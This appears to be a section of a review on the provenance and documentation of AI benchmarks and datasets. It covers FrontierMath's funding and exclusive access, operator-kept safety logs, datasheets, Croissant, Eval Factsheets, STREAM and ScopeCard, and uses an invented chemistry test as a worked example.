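Epoch says the GPT-5.2 Pro result is no evidence of over-fitting, and reports that neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro is statistically significant. But the samples are too small to rule out a sizeable advantage. In the first row, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points higher on the withheld problems to 25 points higher on the others. OpenAI also had the text of all the problems in Tiers 1–3, so this row can measure only the benefit of having the solutions.

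In the Tier 4 rows, OpenAI's models did much better on problems that OpenAI could not see, which suggests that those problems were easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide a modest benefit from access. Testing a rival company's model on both groups would help, because its developer had access to neither. If the rival model's gap between the groups were even larger, OpenAI's access might have helped its own model.

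Keeping FrontierMath's problems private protects them from contamination, but it also prevents independent mathematicians from checking them, whereas anyone can check SWE-bench's tasks. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. More outside readers might have found some of the errors sooner.

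Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the benchmark's page. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, for which Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions and promises not to give any organisation exclusive access. No single sponsor will control the checking, but developers that can pay for access will still have an advantage.

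### When the operator keeps the logs

The operator of a deployed AI system often holds most of the evidence about how well it works. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often mistake records kept for monitoring or regulation for fair comparisons between systems. The operator's choices about which events to log and how to define them can create apparent differences in performance.

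Suppose two companies' driverless cars each travel a million miles and have 100 dangerous near misses. One company's software records 90 of them and the other's records 45, so the second company appears twice as safe. Comparing near misses per mile does not correct this, because the mileage is the same, and more driving would make the false difference look more certain. Arrest records contain a similar error, because heavier policing makes a district look more criminal.

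Lin and colleagues use two American reporting systems to illustrate the problem. California historically required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. The companies chose their own routes and testing strategies, and the reports left out testing in other states and on private roads. The state's motor vehicle department says the reports describe each company's activity and are not meant for comparing companies.

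The federal road safety agency collects crash reports from companies. Companies differ in how much they can learn about a crash, so one whose cars constantly transmit data may report crashes that another would never hear about. Several reports can describe the same crash, and the reports do not include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

Operators can supply data that these public records lack. One study could compare crashes over 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips with estimates for human drivers because Waymo knew its mileage. But Waymo also had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for open methods in such studies and, where feasible, independent replication. They do not reject the studies, since the operator is often the only party with the necessary data. They also propose that anyone comparing systems first specify the ability being compared, the outcome,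 the opportunities for failure, the operating conditions, how the data arose and the standard of comparison.

Their argument rests on official documents and earlier research. They do not measure how much logging differs between companies, so the size of the resulting error is unknown.

### Writing the tasks without setting the rules

An organisation can contribute much of a test's content and still have little say over what the score means. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish two kinds of authority over design. Content authority is the power to contribute tasks, data or languages. Framework authority is the power to decide what counts as harm, which measures and automated graders to use, and how to analyse the results. They separately consider infrastructure authority, or control over the computers, funding, data and access to models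 that an evaluation needs.

They applied these distinctions to the documents of twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa from 2022 to 2025. Five of the projects show the range.

| Project | Control of design | Control of infrastructure | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| International multilingual safety test | external | external | none |
| International test of AI agents | partly Kenyan | external | minimal |
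| AfroBench, covering 64 African languages | African-led | external | partial |
| InkubaLM, by the South African company Lelapa | African-led | partial | partial |
| Speech recognition, by Sunbird AI in Uganda | African-led | African-led | high |

Independence was never more than partial when African researchers controlled only the design. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their classification also involves judgement, since they treat a charitable grant as infrastructure the evaluator controls, but a technology company's free computing credits as only partial control. This is reasonable if the company can withdraw the credits, although Sunbird's grant will also end.

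More computers would not always give the researchers who collect data a role in the evaluation. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card in Barcelona. Its African co-authors received credit for collecting the images, but did not design the evaluation or analyse the results.

In the international test of AI agents that government institutes ran jointly in 2025, different institutes controlled the content and the framework. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought local risks into the test. The lead institutes, from Singapore and the United Kingdom, set the framework, supplied the scoring tools and, according to the reports, ran Kenya's tasks. The automated grader was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice its mistakes in Kiswahili but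 had little control over the grader.

The records do not show that this division of work caused the grader's mistakes, that scores would have changed if Kenya had run the test, or that anyone meant to exclude Kenya. Canada, a rich country, also has no documented role in running models in any of the three joint tests, and the records do not show whether either country wanted that role.

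## Methods of documenting provenance and how far they are used

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the makers of every dataset publish answers to the same set of questions, including who funded the dataset and how it is distributed. The idea came from electronics, where even the simplest component has a sheet of test results and recommended uses. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath years later, it did not explain who had paid for the problems or who could see the solutions.

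### Questionnaires about datasets

A datasheet has seven groups of questions, on motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. One question is whether the data are a sample from a larger set and, if so, how the creators checked that the sample is representative. Others cover who collected the data, what they were paid, when collection took place, and whether the creators kept the raw version. Gebru and colleagues recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data and answer each one at the relevant stage, while the answer can still change a decision. An early version had a separate section on law and ethics, but product teams that tried it tended to avoid those questions, so the researchers spread them across the other sections.

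According to Gebru and colleagues, a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or demonstrate its construct validity, although an answer may reveal a lack of it. They do not intend datasheets as step-by-step logs of where each file came from.

Other questionnaires adapt the idea. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data, which can include the native language and social background of the people who label it. Their background matters when labels depend on local customs, such as whether a clock is a suitable gift. Google released a shorter form, the data card, with a large image dataset. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) describes two more formats. The Data Nutrition Label has 55 questions, mostly with free-text answers. A standard from 19 companies, including IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, adds a way to trace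 where data came from.

### Records that software can read

Provenance recorded as free text is hard for a program to search, so if an exam board withdraws a faulty question, nobody can easily find every benchmark that copied it. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, released PROV, a data model for provenance records, according to Open Provenance's *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization*. PROV has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a question file or an answer key. An activity, such as translation or filtering, uses or produces entities. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. Standard links connect these parts, for example from a file to the older file it came from or to the activity that produced it. In a draft, W3C (2012) explained that organisations could keep their own systems and use PROV to exchange records between them.

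Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) released in February, uses PROV to record the history of a dataset, a file or a single record. The *Croissant Format Specification* also provides for "Responsible AI" fields, including the number of annotations per item, who the annotators were and when the data were collected.

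The Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. This count is poor evidence that provenance is documented, because Hugging Face generates the structural fields, such as column names, from the files themselves, as Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) explain in *CroissantMiner*. The datasets' makers have to supply the account of who labelled the data. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made Croissant's Responsible AI fields compulsory for dataset submissions, which should do more to document provenance than the metadata that platforms generate automatically.

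### Forms made for evaluations

A score depends on the prompts and the grader as well as the data. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a 27-question questionnaire for the evaluation as a whole. It covers who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and what evidence there is that the results are reliable and valid. It has separate entries for the origin of the inputs and the origin of the reference answers.

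The Meta researchers completed three example cards, which show how little a completed form can reveal. The ImageNet card lists the labels as "human annotated", mentions several rounds of validation and estimates that 5% of labels are wrong. It omits that workers only accepted or rejected one proposed label, the flaw that Tsipras and colleagues measured. The card for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, gives its size as 80 questions but describes its design as a continuous arena, which fits Chatbot Arena, a separate project.

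AI companies also publish test results in their own model reports, often without basic details of method. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so readers need to know about such changes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reports on dangerous chemical and biological abilities. A report that follows it gives the number and type of questions, the origin of the grading criteria, the agreement between graders, the exact model version and the number of runs. It also describes the people whose scores form any human baseline, which most of the papers that Kang and colleagues audited did not do adequately.

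STREAM's summary checklist has no separate entry for who wrote the questions or whether the model could have trained on them, so a company could satisfy it and still leave out much of the provenance. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses how an evaluation is reported, not how good it is, so a clear report on a poor test can get full marks.

All these forms rely on the makers' own statements. Li's ScopeCard instead calculates part of the record from the released files. The user supplies the release, the test procedure and a list of the population the release came from. The program reports whether the files are enough to identify what the makers excluded and, if so, what share they excluded. For suitable measures, it also gives the break-even change that would reverse a ranking.

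ScopeCard then tests whether a stated rule reproduces the release. It calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of entries in both the rule's list and the real list divided by the number in either. If a release has 1,000 entries and the stated rule also selects 1,000, of which 900 are the same, the similarity is 900/1,100, or 0.82. ScopeCard accepts a rule as exact at a similarity of 1 and as approximate from 0.95.

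For Gowalla, the place-recommendation benchmark, the similarity between the users in the release and those that the stated rule selects was 0.9999. For Amazon-Book, it was only 0.33. No rule that Li tried for WN18, which supplied WN18RR's entries, scored above 0.595, so it is not yet known how its makers chose the entries. The tool needs the original population, which is not always available, and it searches only a few families of simple rules. Its user tests have so far been internal.

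### A record for an invented chemistry test

Suppose a university group builds a 1,000-question chemistry test for language models. It starts with 2,500 multiple-choice questions from a national exam board and removes the 750 that include a drawing of a molecule. It then tests five models on the remaining 1,750 and drops the 750 questions that three or more models answer correctly. Each entry in the group's provenance record would help a reader avoid a particular mistake.

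| Field | Entry | Wrong conclusion that a reader could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Source | one country's school-leaving exams, 2012–2023 | The score shows skill at university chemistry. |
| First publication | the exam board posts questions and answers every August | A model trained in 2025 must have worked out every answer. |
| Exclusion rule | no questions with drawings (750 of 2,500) | The leading model must also lead on the full exams. |
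| Filter panel | five named models; a question stays if at most two solve it | A panel member that trails an outside model is weaker. |
| Reference labels | exam board's key; chemists re-solved 200 random questions and corrected 10 answers | A model that scores 95% gets one question in twenty wrong. |
| Scoring rule | the program reads the last letter in a reply and marks replies without one wrong | A model that answers in sentences knows less chemistry. |
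| Human baseline | 20 first-year students, 30 minutes for 50 questions | A model above the human score is better than a chemist. |
| Funding and access | company F paid for the test and has all the answers | Company F's model and its rivals took the test on equal terms. |
| Version | 1.1, with the 10 corrected answers | A one-point gain since version 1.0 means that the model improved. |

According to the entry on reference labels, the chemists found errors in 5% of a random sample, so about 40 of the 800 unchecked questions probably have a wrong reference answer. A chemist who answered every question correctly would then score about 96%, and a model that scores 95% may have almost no room to improve on this test. The estimate is rough, because 10 errors in 200 are compatible with anything from about 20 to 70 in the other 800.

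The other entries identify possible problems that a reader would still need to check. For example, a model trained in 2025 may never have seen the exam board's website, and company F may have kept the answers from its developers.

No single format covers everything in the table. A datasheet would include the source, dates, exclusions, funding and versions. Eval Factsheets has an entry for the scoring procedure, and STREAM has several for the human baseline. Li recommends that benchmark makers name the models on a filter panel, state how the vote works and keep each model's answers. If the group also stored the history of each question in PROV form, a program could find every question from a withdrawn exam paper, along with any translations that other groups had made.

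### How much makers document

The widest survey of language-model benchmarks is still the review by Bean and colleagues, which covers 445 papers selected from 46,114 at six leading conferences. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it for all of them, so the usual margin of error is rarely enough. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to test, but almost half of those definitions were contested. The survey covers research papers, so it cannot show how companies document the tests they build for themselves.

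*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 practices, from design to retirement. Quality varied widely, and most benchmarks did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate.

Arda and colleagues measured how much of Croissant's information appears in papers about datasets. Across 602 papers, an average of 19.2 of the 30 fields had an answer. An AI model filled in the fields for 500 of these papers without human review, and people checked the other 102. The table shows selected fields for 88 of the checked papers.

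| Information | Papers that state it, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| How the makers collected the data | 88 |
| Limitations of the data | 85 |
| How the annotators worked | 82 |
| Possible biases | 68 |
| Number of annotations per item | 53 |
| Who the annotators were | 38 |
| When the makers collected the data | 24 |
| What data is missing | 11 |

A blank is harmless when the field does not apply, as with annotator details for a dataset that had no annotators. But dates apply to almost every dataset, and without them a reader cannot easily judge whether a model's training data could include the test data. The papers describe popular datasets, many of them used for training, so these figures do not measure how well a typical benchmark is documented. The missing information may also exist elsewhere, such as on the dataset's web page.

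Studies of those web pages found even larger gaps. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards on Hugging Face, and only 18% described the source of the data. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 cards and found all the recommended sections in 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets, but in only 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads. A program identified the sections by their titles, so these percentages do not show whether the contents were accurate. People mostly use the popular datasets, so the cards for the datasets they use tend to be more complete than the average card. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared four repositories and found that very few datasets had more than half of the information it looked for.

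Records also lose information as data passes from one user to another. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for training language models. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%. The project's later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets found restrictive licences on fewer than a third, although more than 80% of the source material prohibited commercial use. Licences do not affect evaluation scores, but if legal restrictions can be lost when someone repackages a dataset, so can notes about ambiguous labels.

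### Whether readers notice more

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets in a randomised experiment with 23 machine-learning engineers. Each received 171 photographs and a request from an invented chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to detect faces on its security cameras and later recognise repeat offenders. Boyd had deliberately chosen photographs of mostly white (89%) and male (71%) people, so a system trained on them might do worse on everyone else. Eleven engineers also received a datasheet, where they could read that the photographs came from a website with mostly white and male users. All 23 engineers spent about 25 minutes planning their approach while thinking aloud.

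Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that datasheets help. The groups differed less on the imbalance in the photographs, which five engineers with a datasheet and four without one mentioned unprompted. The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and the news may have made both groups more alert to racial bias.

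The engineers' comments as they worked show more clearly how a datasheet can help. One read that the photographs were a random sample, wondered how representative they were, and then mentioned that image processing often has trouble with skin tones. The four engineers who suggested replacing the dataset all had the datasheet. But one of them was also partly reassured just by its existence, taking it as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns. Length was also a problem, since three engineers opened the datasheet, remarked on how long it was, and left it until they had a question.

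Asking directly also worked well. When Boyd asked afterwards whether there were any ethical or legal issues, 22 of the 23 engineers could name one. A short prompt at the right moment may therefore achieve much of what a long document does.

The experiment was about training data and ethical problems, so it does not show whether documentation helps people interpret test scores. Researchers could test this by giving the chemistry record to half of their participants and counting how many of the nine wrong conclusions each group accepts.

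### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and test data. These practices must cover how the data was collected, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was first collected. They must also cover labelling, cleaning, and assumptions about what the data measures. The data must be relevant to the system's purpose, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for that purpose. The Act's list of required technical documents uses the term "datasheets" for descriptions of training data.

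These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Most developers of general-purpose models already have a narrower duty to document the type and provenance of their training, testing and validation data, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Neither rule applies to a university group that only publishes a benchmark, and neither requires a company to tell the public where its test data came from.

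### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Gebru and colleagues accept that writing a datasheet always takes time, and they expect dataset makers to do it only if it fits into their existing work. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports a study in which 14 people at one large technology company answered questions from datasheets. The participants wanted as much automation as possible. Gebru and colleagues oppose automation because makers who answer by hand may notice a problem and change how they collect the data. The two views are partly compatible, since software can log file versions and processing steps while people explain why they chose one source over another.

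AI models can also draft the record from a finished paper. Arda and colleagues compared 24 systems, and the best was Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass. This cost about 13 cents per paper. On a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly correct answers, it averaged 0.94 on how the makers collected the data, 0.74 on the dates and 0.55 on the number of annotations per item. Four designs that split the work into several steps cost 1.5 to 5.7 times as much with the same model and did worse overall. They often left a field empty even when the paper contained the answer.

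The human reviewers in this study saw the AI's answer first, and 83.4% of their ratings were "fully correct". Like ImageNet's workers, they may have accepted some answers that they would not have given themselves. Models also cannot extract information that is missing from a paper, and 64 of the 88 papers did not give collection dates.

Publishing details about annotators can threaten their privacy. If only one member of a small team is over 60, a table of ratings by age reveals that person's ratings. But omitting all information about annotators makes some problems impossible to detect. Geva and colleagues could identify the habits of individual writers only because three benchmarks had recorded who wrote each item. Benchmark makers can usually protect annotators by replacing names with codes and publishing totals for larger groups.

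The need for secrecy is a more serious objection to documentation for private test sets, whose makers fear contamination, but most of the chemistry record would reveal no answers. The group could publish the exclusion rule, the names of the panel models and the details of the human baseline while keeping all 1,000 questions private. Some details are dangerous to publish, for example in tests about biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show these to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, but they no longer rely on the developer's word alone.

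Companies have another reason not to document provenance, since a datasheet may expose them to legal risk or reveal trade secrets. This affects the most useful details first. For example, admitting that it took test questions from a source without permission may harm a company far more than stating how many questions the test has.

### Records that are late, wrong or ignored

*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) points out that dataset makers mostly write documentation after the data exists. By then they may have forgotten details, and it is too late to change the collection. Gebru and colleagues wrote datasheets for two older datasets, but they had chosen ones whose creators left exemplary documentation. No full account of MNIST survived. Using software to log the collection as it happens avoids most of this problem, although the log will lack any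 reasons that nobody entered.

A record can also be wrong, as Li's audit showed, and few readers check. A program can confirm that a field in Croissant's format has an entry, but not that the entry is true. Where the original population is available, checks like ScopeCard's are therefore more valuable than another questionnaire. Otherwise, makers can at least keep the rejected items and the code that selected the rest, so that others can repeat the selection.

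Accurately documenting a dataset's flaws does not fix them. Researchers have described the problems with the COMPAS data for years, and others still use it as a benchmark. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets are not a complete solution to bias. Their main defence is that an informed user can choose a better dataset, and one with no alternative can make a narrower claim. For instance, a reader of the chemistry record could claim only that a model does well on one country's school exams. The roughly 40 wrong answers would still count against good models until the group paid chemists to solve the other 800 questions.
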